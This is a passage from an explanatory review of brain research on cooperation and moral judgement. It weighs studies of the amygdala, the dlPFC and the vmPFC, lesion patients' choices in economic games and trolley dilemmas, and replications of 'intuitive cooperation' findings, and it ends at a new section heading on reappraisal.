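$$E(\text{give}) = 0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 0 = 120 \qquad E(\text{keep}) = 0.1 \times 300 + 0.9 \times 100 = 120$$

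Fermin and colleagues chose these probabilities so that neither choice would pay better in the long run. Giving was therefore mainly a riskier bet and not much of a sacrifice. A participant who gave ended up with nothing 40 per cent of the time, and some of the people who gave most often may simply have minded that risk less.

The researchers also measured each person's social value orientation, a general preference for how to divide resources between oneself and others. The usual tests ask people to choose between divisions of points. One question might offer 500 points each; 560 for oneself and 300 for the other person; or 500 for oneself and 100 for the other. A prosocial person prefers the equal split, which also gives the pair the most in total. An individualist takes the 560, and a competitive person chooses the third option because it gives the largest lead. The neuroscientist Chris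 Frith estimates in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Fairness Comes Down to Individual Differences in Gut Reactions* (2014) that about 60 per cent of people are prosocial, 30 per cent individualists and 10 per cent competitive. Fermin and colleagues grouped everyone who was not prosocial together as "proself".

The researchers recruited 41 students and excluded eight, for reasons such as head movement and medication. That left 15 prosocial and 18 self-regarding people, who each played 30 rounds as the first player. Both groups gave less often when the stakes were higher, but the prosocial group gave more often at every stake. This difference between the groups is not very informative, because they had been classified partly by whether they cooperated in an earlier round of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

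### Two groups, two patterns of activity

Prosocial people had a larger left amygdala than self-regarding people, and people with a larger left amygdala cooperated more. Self-regarding people had a larger right dlPFC, and people with a larger left dlPFC cooperated less. Fermin and colleagues also searched the whole brain, partly with a more lenient threshold, and found that prosocial people had more grey matter in the left cerebellum, while self-regarding people had more in the anterior cingulate cortex and part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

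The researchers then looked at brain activity in the four to six seconds between the moment a participant saw the stake and the moment the participant was allowed to answer. Averaged over all choices, the dlPFC was more active in self-regarding people and the amygdala was more active in prosocial people. The patterns over time were:

| | Self-regarding people | Prosocial people |
|---|---|---|
| dlPFC | Rose early, whether they gave or kept | Rose late, and only when they kept |
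| Amygdala | No significant rise | Rose early, whether they gave or kept |

Fermin and colleagues concluded that self-regarding people deliberate whether or not they end up cooperating, and cooperate when they expect to benefit. They also concluded that prosocial people start with an automatic inclination to cooperate, and deliberate only when they are going to act against it. For prosocial people, this is a default-and-correct theory with cooperation as the default.

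### Other explanations of the scans

The scans fit this theory, but they cannot show that the cooperation was automatic. The scanner took one image of the brain every two seconds, while amygdala neurons can distinguish between faces within a fraction of a second. An "early" rise in this experiment could therefore come after a good deal of thought. Participants also had to wait for the signal to answer, so their response times could not show whether they had decided quickly. Fermin and colleagues did not test whether participants still cooperated when hurried or distracted. They inferred from the amygdala's activity that the process was automatic, which is a reverse inference.

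In prosocial people, amygdala activity also did not differ significantly between giving and keeping the money, on either side of the brain. If the amygdala pushed them towards giving, one might expect more activity when they gave. The push could be constant, with the dlPFC sometimes overriding it, or the amygdala might instead respond to how much the situation matters to the person. *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions* supports the second explanation. There, the left amygdala was active both when people and their human partners cooperated and when people exploited a computer, and the paper suggests that this activity reflected intense feelings in both cases.

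The activity analysis covered only small parts of the two regions. Fermin and colleagues used the patches of the left amygdala and left dlPFC whose volume had correlated with cooperation, and mirrored them for the right side. Activity and volume are separate measurements, so the result is not simply circular. But the researchers already knew that cooperative and selfish people differed in these patches, and a patch with more grey matter may give a stronger signal for that reason alone.

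A correlation between amygdala volume and cooperation also doesn't show which came first. Fermin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put monkeys into social groups of different sizes and found that grey matter in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex increased with group size. Years of cooperating might likewise change a person's amygdala. The size of these correlations is also very uncertain because the study included only 33 people.

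The late rise in the dlPFC is the main evidence that prosocial people have to deliberate to be selfish. It was only just significant (p = 0.048 on the left and 0.044 on the right), and it could also be explained by moral conflict. Prosocial people tend to see the game in moral terms, and Fermin and colleagues acknowledge that "consideration to defect may elicit in prosocials a moral conflict". The dlPFC would then help them resolve the conflict and weigh the harm that a selfish choice would do. They would still be deliberating, but about right and wrong, so the region would not be specialised for pursuing gain.

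If the dlPFC serves self-interest, disrupting it should make people more generous, but neither of the two meta-analyses of stimulation studies found this effect. Their averages could hide opposite effects in prosocial and self-regarding people. To find out, researchers would need to measure social value orientation before stimulating the brain.

### Do people cooperate by intuition?

In *Activity in the amygdala elicited by unfair divisions predicts social value orientation*, Haruno and Frith (2010) gave better evidence that a prosocial response can be automatic. They scanned prosocial and individualistic people and found that amygdala activity predicted how strongly the prosocial ones disliked unequal divisions. Giving people a second mental task did not affect this dislike, so it presumably needs little working memory, which is one mark of an automatic process.

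In a follow-up by Masahiko Haruno, Minoru Kimura and Frith, participants accepted or refused offers to split ¥500 while remembering a five-digit number, which was either a new random number each time or always 12345. The harder task, remembering random numbers, made prosocial people more prosocial and individualists more individualistic. Frith told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that he had expected it to make no difference.

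That result supports the part of Fermin's theory about prosocial people, who did seem to be prosocial by intuition, but contradicts the part about individualists. If individualists depended on deliberation to be selfish, distracting them should have made them less selfish, but it made them more selfish. Frontal regions responded to unfair offers in this experiment, but their response was unrelated to social value orientation. Responding to an offer is different from making the first move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each study's findings may hold for its own game. But together they give little reason to think that selfishness in general is deliberate.

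The best-known claim about intuitive cooperation comes from a 2012 behavioral study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. They asked groups of four anonymous people to contribute money to a common project. Those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait, which suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate. Fermin and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence when they predicted that the amygdala would drive cooperation.

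*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new attempts to reproduce one of the original experiments, all with plans registered in advance. Among everyone assigned to a condition, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait. The same calculation on the original data showed people under time pressure contributing 8.6 points more.

The result depended on which participants were included. In the replications, 65.9 per cent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5 per cent of those in the other condition answered too soon. The original analysis, which excluded everyone who broke the time limits, showed a difference of 15.31 points. The same exclusions produced a difference of 10.37 points in the replications, even though time pressure had no overall effect.

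Suppose, for example, that half of all people decide quickly and contribute 80 per cent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 40 per cent. Time pressure does not change what anyone contributes, so the average is 60 per cent with or without it. If the researchers leave out everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick half remains in the time-pressure group. That group's average is then 80 per cent, so time pressure appears to raise contributions by 20 percentage points.

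De Neys interprets the meta-analyses as showing that deliberation makes very little difference, if any, which agrees with the replication. The general claim that people cooperate by intuition therefore has little support. But intuition might strengthen whatever preference a person already has. If time pressure acts as distraction did in Haruno's second experiment, it could make some people more generous and others more selfish, and the two effects could largely cancel out in the average.

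Liu and colleagues (2019) treated the division of money that each person likes best as a reference point. They found that in more prosocial people, amygdala activity reflected how far a possible division was from that point. A nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin strengthened this signal. It also led people who were more individualistic to behave more generously, but did not change the behaviour of more prosocial people. The signal reflects a comparison between an option and a standard, which is more than an impulse to share.

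### Giving to friends and strangers

Researchers can test whether generosity depends on the amygdala by studying people with amygdala damage. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) tested five women from the South African group with BLA damage and 16 healthy women from similar backgrounds. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Giving brings the divider no return, so researchers usually treat it as a measure of altruism.

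*The (In)Stability of Social Preferences* (Lüpken, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. Each woman first chose people from her life and placed them on a scale of social distance from 1 (the person she felt closest to) through 50 (someone she had seen several times but could not name) to 100 (a stranger on the street). She could not choose relatives or members of her household, because money given to them might have come back to her. In each round she received 200 South African rand (about $11) and decided how much to share with one of eight people.

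Most people give less as social distance increases, which psychologists call social discounting. Jones and Rachlin, in *Social Discounting*, found that a simple curve describes the decline:

$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN}$$

Here v is the amount a person gives to someone at social distance N, V is the amount she would give at a distance of zero, and k determines how fast her giving falls. The values below are invented, with V = 100:

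| Social distance N | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 91 |
| 10 | 67 | 50 |
| 50 | 29 | 17 |

The two people in this example give a best friend almost the same amount, but at a distance of 50, the one with the higher k gives little more than half as much as the other.

Four of the five patients resembled the person with the higher k. They were about as generous as the healthy women to the people closest to them, but their giving fell faster with distance. The fifth patient gave almost nothing to anyone, even her best friend, so her curve was low and unusually flat. Over the whole scale, the patients gave significantly less than the healthy women. Kalenscher and colleagues found no differences in empathy, personality or the size of the women's social networks that could explain this, although with five patients they could easily have missed one.

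The comparison between the groups is better evidence than the number of patients with unusual values. All five patients had values of k outside the 95 per cent confidence interval for the healthy group, but such an interval normally shows how precisely researchers know a group's typical value. Individuals vary much more widely than that, so some of the healthy women may have fallen outside it too.

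On its own, this experiment suggests that the BLA makes people more generous to those they are not close to. Experiments on rats suggest something similar. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) describes earlier work by Tobias Kalenscher's team, in which rats chose between getting a treat alone and getting the same treat while another rat got one too. Healthy rats often preferred rewarding both, while rats with BLA damage had no such preference.

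### Trusting strangers with money

In another game, BLA damage seemed to make people more generous. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013) had patients with selective BLA damage play a trust game. One player decides how much money to send, the researchers increase that amount, and a second player receives it and decides how much to send back. If the researchers triple the money, for example, someone who sends 10 units profits if the other player returns more than 10 of the 30 received. The patients sent nearly twice as much to strangers as healthy people did.

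The obvious explanations for this did not fit the results. The patients did not take unusual risks when no other person was involved, they did not expect to get more money back, and they did not consider people more trustworthy. Van Honk and colleagues concluded that the patients were not investing for personal gain. They proposed that the BLA supports actions that people choose for their results and regulates the central-medial amygdala, which supports impulsive actions. On this account, damage to the BLA would leave generous impulses unchecked.

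This explanation resembles the one for the escape experiments, in which the BLA restrained freezing. It is also a problem for Fermin's theory, because if the BLA produced automatic cooperation, patients without a working BLA should have trusted strangers less. The theory could still be right if the impulse to cooperate comes from the central-medial amygdala. Fermin and colleagues could not check this properly, because they searched for volume differences in the amygdala as a whole.

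A single round with a stranger cannot show whether patients would learn from being cheated, so in 2019 Rosenberger and colleagues had five BLA patients play repeatedly with one trustworthy and one untrustworthy partner. Healthy people learned to send more to the trustworthy partner, but the patients kept treating both alike. In a similar task without a partner, the patients learned from good outcomes but not from bad ones. Their trust may therefore reflect a more general difficulty in learning from losses, which would make them similar to the amygdala patients who did badly at the Iowa gambling task.

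The BLA and the CeA also seem to have different roles when healthy people learn whom to trust. *Basolateral and central amygdala orchestrate how we learn whom to trust* reports that the two regions were most active in different phases of a repeated trust game. This supports the conclusion from the patient studies that the amygdala is not one system with a single effect on cooperation, although such small neighbouring regions are hard to separate with fMRI.

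### Producing generosity or adjusting it

Kalenscher argues in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that the BLA helps people use what they know about a social situation to balance their own interests against someone else's, rather than promoting or preventing generosity in general. Without it, people fall back on simple defaults. In a trust game, the default may be to assume that others are trustworthy, perhaps a habit from childhood, while in a dictator game it may be to keep the money unless the other person is someone very close to them.

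An experiment that began in November 2025 was meant to test whether the patients have trouble balancing interests, so it removed the need to divide money. The women squeezed a handheld device, and the harder they squeezed, the more money someone else received. Lüpken had helped to develop this task and tested it on healthy people with imaginary money. Those participants squeezed less hard for people who were more socially distant, but they made more effort for the person closest to them than for themselves. According to Nautilus, the patients squeezed as hard for strangers as for people they loved. The magazine gives no figures, so it is unclear how large or consistent the effect was.

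The results from the patients now look like this:

| Task | Cost of being generous | Behaviour of BLA patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, close friend | Money | Four of five gave normal amounts |
| Dictator game, distant person | Money | Gave less than healthy people |
| Trust game, stranger | Money, some of which may come back | Sent nearly twice as much as healthy people |
| Effort task, stranger | Physical effort | Squeezed as hard as for loved ones |

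The table as a whole fits the idea that the BLA adjusts generosity to circumstances better than the idea that it simply produces or simply restrains generosity. Under either of those alternatives, the patients' generosity should have changed in the same direction in all of these tasks, decreasing if the BLA produces generosity and increasing if it restrains it. Rosenberger's experiment supports the adjustment idea most directly, because the researchers changed only the partner and the patients did not respond to the change.

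The dictator game results fit the theory less well than they first appear to. A person who could not take social distance into account should give everyone about the same amount, just as the patients reportedly put in about the same effort for everyone. But in the dictator game, most of the patients responded to distance more strongly than healthy people did. Kalenscher suggests that they had two defaults, helping close friends and otherwise keeping the money. That is possible, but he and his colleagues identified these defaults after seeing the results. A theory that can assume a selfish default in one game and a generous one in another can explain almost anything. The idea that the dlPFC serves whatever goal a person holds has the same problem.

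The theory would be more convincing if it predicted the result of a new experiment. Researchers could have the patients play the trust game with the people they had named for the dictator game. If trusting others is their default, they should send large amounts however socially distant the other person is. Researchers could also measure the patients' defaults by making them answer under time pressure, then change the circumstances to see who adapts. Elizabeth Phelps, a psychologist at Harvard who was not involved, told Nautilus that she found the emerging theory intriguing but was not yet entirely convinced.

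A larger study of different patients suggests that amygdala damage does not necessarily make people care less about others. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), Scheffer, Reber and colleagues tested 21 people with damage to the amygdala on one side, 22 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of children, participants chose either to focus on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The amygdala patients chose feelings 43 per cent of the time, the other patients 39 per cent and the healthy people 52 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant, and a second task about imagining another person's reaction gave a similar result.

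Scheffer and colleagues expected the amygdala patients to choose empathy more often, partly because of S.M., who once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger. The result did not support that prediction or the idea that the amygdala is necessary for wanting to empathise. But these patients still had one working amygdala, which may have been enough. Wanting to know what someone feels is also different from giving that person money.

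Adjusting generosity may also depend on the vmPFC. Kalenscher told Nautilus that the BLA and the vmPFC might combine self-interest and concern for others into a single signal, though he called the idea speculative. Two experiments on patients with vmPFC damage make it more plausible. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, such patients seemed more trusting than healthy people, much like the BLA patients. An earlier study had found no difference, but it let participants choose only whether to trust, not how much, which may have hidden a moderate effect.

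The other experiment is considerably larger than most lesion studies. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a device for two to ten credits, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. They were less willing to work for the stranger, and squeezed less hard when they did.

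The effect depended on which part of the vmPFC was damaged. People with damage near the midline were less willing to help, while people with damage further to the side were more willing than patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. As with the amygdala, neighbouring parts of the vmPFC seem to have opposite effects on generosity, so neither region can be described simply as a source of generosity or selfishness.

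## Sacrificing one person to save many

In the best-known two-system theory of moral judgement, an emotional reaction makes people refuse to kill one person to save several, while the dlPFC supports the calculation that favours the killing. The psychologist Joshua Greene based the theory on brain scans, and patients with vmPFC damage gave it strong early support. If the amygdala supplies the emotional reaction, people with amygdala damage should also find such a killing easier to accept, but the South African patients with BLA damage almost never accept it.

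### The switch and the footbridge

Greene's theory began with a puzzle that philosophers call the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions sacrifice one person to save five, but people judge them differently. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Cummins and Cummins (2012) asked students whether each action was appropriate, and 80 per cent approved of the switch while 15 per cent approved of the push.

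Researchers call approving the sacrifice in these dilemmas a utilitarian judgement and refusing it a deontological one. A utilitarian judgement favours the action with the best overall consequences. A deontological judgement treats some actions, such as killing an innocent person, as wrong even when they would have better consequences. In practice, the labels describe only a person's answer, not the reason for it. Someone who refuses to push the stranger might be respecting a duty or might doubt that a body would stop a trolley.

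According to Greene, a fast emotional reaction against harming someone competes with a slower calculation of how many lives an action would save. The reaction to pushing a man to his death is strong and usually wins, while the reaction to flipping a switch is weaker, so the calculation usually wins. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes the mature theory, in which the emotional route runs from the amygdala and nearby regions to the medial prefrontal cortex, the dlPFC does the calculating, and the anterior cingulate cortex detects conflict between the two.

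### The scans behind the theory

In 2001, Greene and his colleagues used fMRI to compare "personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge case, with "impersonal" ones, like the switch case. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the angular gyrus, areas that researchers at the time associated with emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dlPFC and in parietal regions that also support working memory. People were slowest when they approved of a personal harm, as if they had to overcome a reaction against it.

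Quinlan and Cohen point out that these scans compared types of dilemma and did not show that people who approved of the sacrifice used different regions from people who refused it. Most of the "emotional" regions also belong to the default mode network, which is active when people remember the past or imagine events. These regions may have been more active during personal dilemmas only because those dilemmas are easier to picture.

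A 2004 study by Greene's group directly compared brain activity for the two answers, using difficult personal dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. Part of the prefrontal cortex that the group called the anterior dlPFC was more active when people approved of the killing. The amygdala responded more to personal dilemmas than to impersonal ones, and the anterior cingulate cortex was more active in difficult personal dilemmas than in easy ones. These results fit the theory. However, a posterior cingulate area that the group had linked to emotion was also more active for utilitarian answers, which doesn't fit the theory.

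It is also doubtful whether the activity reported in the 2004 study was in the dlPFC. *Cold or calculating?* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) gives its coordinates, which are only 16 mm from the brain's midline. Critics noted that area 46, the core of the dlPFC, showed no special activity for utilitarian answers.

### Damage to the vmPFC

If an emotional reaction makes people refuse to sacrifice one person to save many, people who lack that reaction should refuse less often. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young et al., 2007) tested this with six people who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The vmPFC patients had weak bodily responses to disturbing pictures, and most had severely reduced empathy and guilt, but their intelligence was largely intact.

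Everyone read 50 scenarios, each ending with a question about what they would do. Eighteen scenarios raised no moral question, 11 were impersonal dilemmas and 21 were personal ones. The vmPFC patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much like everyone else. They also rejected personal harms that had little justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

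The difference appeared in the 13 personal dilemmas on which the other participants disagreed. On these, the vmPFC patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times the healthy group's and 5.4 times the other patients'. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise an approval rate of one third to 70 per cent.

This is good evidence that the vmPFC helps people refuse to sacrifice one person to save many. The patients gave unusual answers only when the harm would save others, so they had not become indifferent to harm in general. The result is much weaker evidence about the dlPFC. The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza argued that it counted against Greene, because the damage included the frontal area that the 2004 study had linked to utilitarian answers. Greene replied that people without the emotional reaction have no conflict to resolve, and can still calculate with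 area 46, which was intact. The reply is coherent, but the 2004 study had found no link between area 46 and utilitarian answers.

Damage to the vmPFC also affects more than the reaction against harm. Koenigs and colleagues note that patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than healthy people, apparently because they control their anger poorly. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* adds that these patients judge actions mainly by their results and tend to ignore whether someone meant to do harm. This focus on results may partly explain why they approve of sacrificing one person to save many.

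### Patients who would not flip the switch

Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) tested the emotional route more directly, in patients with amygdala damage. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, they translated the same 50 scenarios into Afrikaans and gave them to five of the South African patients with BLA damage and to 11 healthy people from the same area, of similar age, IQ, religion and social background.

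| Scenarios | Patients' "yes" answers compared with healthy people's |
|---|---|
| Non-moral | 3 percentage points higher (not significant) |
| Moral, without a sacrifice of life | 8 points lower (not significant) |
| Moral, sacrificing a life to save others | 61 points lower |

In the switch dilemma, all 11 healthy people diverted the trolley and none of the five patients did. The sample is tiny, but luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the damage made no difference, the probability that the five people who refused would be exactly the five patients is

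$$\frac{1}{\binom{16}{5}} = \frac{1}{4368} \approx 0.0002$$

In a dilemma about testing a vaccine, 10 of the 11 healthy people would sacrifice one person to save millions, but none of the patients would. The gap between the groups was about as large when the sacrifice would save the participant's own life.

This is the opposite of the effect of vmPFC damage, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the amygdala only produces the reaction against harm, because damaging the source of that reaction should make sacrifices easier to approve. Greene's theory could still be right if the reaction comes from the CeA, which is intact in these patients. But then one part of the amygdala would help people refuse a sacrifice and another would help them accept it, so the amygdala could not belong only to the emotional side of the theory.

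### Blind to outcomes, or too averse to harm?

Van Honk and colleagues explain the refusals using the distinction between model-free and model-based valuation, which Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed in 2013 to replace the one between emotion and reason. Model-free valuation counts against pushing someone because pushing people has led to punishment and distress in the past. Model-based valuation favours the outcome in which more people survive. Drawing on rodent experiments, van Honk and colleagues propose that the BLA supports valuing outcomes and the CeA supports valuing actions. A person without a working BLA would then respond to the act of killing, however many lives it saved.

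This proposal fits the experiments in which monkeys with amygdala damage kept choosing objects that hid a food they no longer wanted. It fits the patients' other answers less well, because some of the non-moral scenarios also require people to compare outcomes. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) quotes one in which people decide whether to steer a harvesting machine towards twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten. People who could not value outcomes should struggle with such decisions, but the patients answered the non-moral scenarios similarly to healthy people.

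The switch dilemma is also a problem for the proposal. According to Crockett (2013), *Models of morality*, pushing a person has been linked to bad outcomes in the past and flipping a switch has not. Patients who relied on model-free values should therefore have been fairly willing to flip the switch, but none of them was. Across all the moral scenarios, their approval rate was 39 points lower than that of healthy people in impersonal dilemmas and 28 points lower in personal ones, so they were no closer to normal when the harm was indirect.

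Crockett's account also includes Pavlovian responses, which may explain the refusals better. The prospect of something awful can suppress any action, whether a push or the flip of a switch. When van Honk and colleagues asked the patients about the switch dilemma afterwards, all five understood the consequences of their choice. Four said they could not sacrifice the one person because it was too upsetting or because it "hurts too much". The fifth could not explain her decision, while all the healthy people mentioned the five lives.

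These answers suggest an aversion that the patients could not restrain, much like their exaggerated startle when a threat was close but escapable. The question was what they would do, so they may even have thought it right to flip the switch but felt unable to do it. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024) classes such questions as hypothetical choices, not moral judgements. Van Honk and colleagues advise some caution because the interviews took place after the decisions and covered only one dilemma.

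The patients gave normal answers in only one sacrificial dilemma, which was about whether to encourage the use of a vaccine that would protect many people but make a small number ill. More than half of each group said yes. An unrestrained aversion would also explain this result, because the aversion should be weaker when nobody has to harm an identifiable person.

Crockett describes another Pavlovian effect, in which people stop following a line of thought when it reaches something terrible. She uses it to explain why people find it worse to drop a man through a trapdoor to block a trolley than to divert the trolley towards him. Suppose saving five people is worth +5 and killing one is worth –1, so either action is worth +4 overall. When the trolley is diverted, the man's death is a side effect, so someone who avoids thinking about it still counts the +5. With the trapdoor, the five survive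 only because he dies, so someone who stops at his death never reaches the benefit and counts 0. This effect cannot explain the BLA patients' refusals, because it would make diverting the trolley easier to accept.

Patients might refuse to sacrifice one person because they fail to value outcomes or because they are excessively averse to causing harm, and the dilemmas cannot fully separate these explanations. Van Honk and colleagues include both in their theory, proposing that BLA damage deprives the vmPFC of information about outcomes and also removes a restraint on the CeA and the vmPFC. A clearer test would avoid killing altogether, for example by asking the patients whether they would steer a rescue boat towards five drowning people or towards one. Patients who cannot value outcomes should have no preference, while those who are only too averse to causing harm should save the five.

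Van Honk and colleagues also speculate that the patients do not routinely distinguish between themselves and others. They cite *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), which found that people rely more on model-free learning to avoid harming others than to avoid harming themselves. But in the later dictator game, patients from the same group gave less money to distant people than healthy women did. Kalenscher and colleagues took that result, too, as evidence that the BLA supports model-based valuation. If losing one process can make people either unusually protective of strangers or unusually selfish towards them, the theory needs to predict when each will happen.

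### Damage to the hippocampus

People with no visible damage to the amygdala can still become less willing to sacrifice one person to save others. McCormick and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 11 healthy men and to five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus supports memory and the imagining of scenes. In the 13 difficult personal dilemmas, the patients approved 34 per cent of the sacrifices and the healthy men approved 65 per cent. The patients' amygdalas were normal in size but may have worked differently after losing normal input from the hippocampus.

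These patients also described their refusals as gut feelings. Most healthy men had pictured the difficult dilemmas in vivid detail, but most patients had not. McCormick and colleagues suggest that when people cannot picture the future benefits of a sacrifice, their aversion to harm dominates. The patients' skin responses were stronger than the healthy men's, which fits this idea, but this was also true in the non-moral scenarios, so the patients may have been more aroused in general.

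Other evidence on the hippocampus is inconsistent. Van Honk and colleagues describe a group of patients with hippocampal damage whose judgements were normal overall, although a minority were much more utilitarian than usual. They also mention a patient with damage to the hippocampus and to the amygdala on both sides who made more utilitarian judgements, unlike the patients with damage only to the BLA.

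Healthy people's answers also vary so much between studies that comparing patients across them is risky. McCormick and colleagues report that Koenigs's vmPFC patients approved about 70 per cent of the sacrifices in the difficult dilemmas. Given the odds ratio of 4.7, the healthy people in that American study must have approved about a third. The British patients with hippocampal damage approved about the same share, while the healthy British men approved them at nearly the same rate as the American vmPFC patients.

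### What a utilitarian answer reveals

Greene's theory treats a utilitarian answer as the product of deliberate calculation. The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that this confuses the content of a judgement with the process behind it. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) argues that deliberation can lead to either kind of answer, depending on which one people find intuitive. Kahane also doubts that people who approve of the push are reasoning as utilitarians, because they usually consider it permissible, whereas utilitarianism would require it.

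Kahane and his colleagues tested this with dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is intuitive, such as whether to lie to avoid hurting someone. Most people find the deontological choice, telling a painful truth, counterintuitive. Brain scans showed similar patterns of activity for counterintuitive answers, whether they were utilitarian or deontological. The extra prefrontal activity in Greene's 2004 study may therefore have come from resisting an intuition rather than from giving a utilitarian answer.

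Wiech and colleagues found that people can also reach the same utilitarian answer in different ways. They gave 16 people personality questionnaires and scanned them as they considered such dilemmas. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking approved more sacrifices (correlation 0.51), but so did those who scored high on a trait that includes low empathy (0.58). The two traits were unrelated. Correlations from 16 people are very imprecise, but the result agrees with the vmPFC study, in which people approved more sacrifices without any sign of calculating more.

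In 2018, Paul Conway, Greene and colleagues replied with a method that estimates concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately. It compares harmful actions that would save more lives with harmful actions that would do little good. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer, and D the probability that aversion to harm determines it when concern for outcomes does not. Then

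$$P(\text{reject, little good}) = U + (1-U)D \qquad P(\text{reject, saves more}) = (1-U)D$$

U is the rate at which a person rejects harms that do little good, minus the rate at which they reject harms that save more lives. Suppose Ann rejects 90 per cent of the first kind and 60 per cent of the second, while Ben rejects 60 and 30 per cent. Both have U = 0.3, but D is 0.86 for Ann and 0.43 for Ben. Ben approves many more life-saving sacrifices only because he is less averse to harm.

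Conway and colleagues found that utilitarian answers reflect both greater concern for outcomes and weaker aversion to harm, and that professional philosophers' answers reflected the real dispute between the two moral theories. These findings are a good response to the charge that the dilemmas have nothing to do with utilitarianism, but they do not resolve Kahane's objection about process, because concern for outcomes could itself be automatic.

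The method would not explain the BLA patients' refusals either. Someone who rejects every harmful action gets U = 0 and D = 1, whether they ignore outcomes or cannot bear to cause harm. Quinlan and Cohen add that the formulas assume each process always leads to its assigned answer.

Imagined choices may also be a poor guide to real ones. In another 2018 experiment, Dries Bostyn and colleagues told people that five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. Sixteen per cent let the five mice receive the shock, whereas 34 per cent of people who only read about the situation said they would. People's answers to questionnaires about hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

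### Hurrying and distracting people

If utilitarian answers depend on deliberation, they should take longer and be less common when people are hurried or distracted. Utilitarian answers were slower in Greene's 2001 study, but this difference disappeared in a 2009 reanalysis that excluded a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the proposed action.

Greene pointed instead to a 2008 experiment in which people judged dilemmas while looking for the number 5 in a stream of digits. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the task would make utilitarian answers less common, but it did not.

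Cummins and Cummins found fewer utilitarian answers when they allowed students only about four seconds to decide. The effect remained when they reworded the question so that "no" was the utilitarian answer, so hurried people were not simply saying "no" more often. But other results did not fit the theory. People often answered quickly when a dilemma combined direct physical force with intentional harm, which should produce the most conflict. Looking at pleasant photographs, which should weaken a negative reaction, made people refuse more often.

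Later results are mixed. *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) cites studies in which time pressure made utilitarian judgements less common, made them more common or had no effect. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes several experiments in which remembering dots or digits reduced utilitarian choices. In one of them, the memory task made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but no less willing to kill one to save 500.

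The largest of these experiments, by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues in 2016, tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither time pressure nor a second task changed how often they gave utilitarian answers. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (2026) still cites evidence that hurried people make more deontological judgements. But after reviewing the research in December 2025, Quinlan and Cohen judged the evidence for the theory contradictory and weak.

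Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested more directly which answer comes first. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind and then let them reconsider. About 74 per cent of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, and only 11 per cent changed from deontological to utilitarian. Most people who ended with a utilitarian answer had therefore started with one. This is strong evidence against the idea that people usually reach utilitarian answers by correcting a deontological first response.

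Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron concluded from response times that the reasons for and against a sacrifice are usually available together, and that people weigh them against each other. This could still involve two processes that compete from the start. Quinlan and Cohen favour a model with a single process, in which people gather evidence about which option is worth more until the difference is large enough to decide. In this model, a reluctance to push someone acts as a bias towards doing nothing. They report that it explains more than 90 per cent of the variation in people's choices and response times. One process can therefore lead people either to accept or to reject a sacrifice, although separate brain regions could still supply the values that it compares.

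## Reinterpreting a distressing picture

Many dual-system accounts assume that the dlPFC can reduce activity in the amygdala. Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation to change the emotion it causes. Reappraisal experiments test the assumption more directly than gambles or moral dilemmas do, because researchers tell participants to calm an emotion. Reappraisal makes people report feeling better, but the largest brain-imaging studies, published in October 2026, found no reliable change in amygdala activity.

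### The task and the early scans

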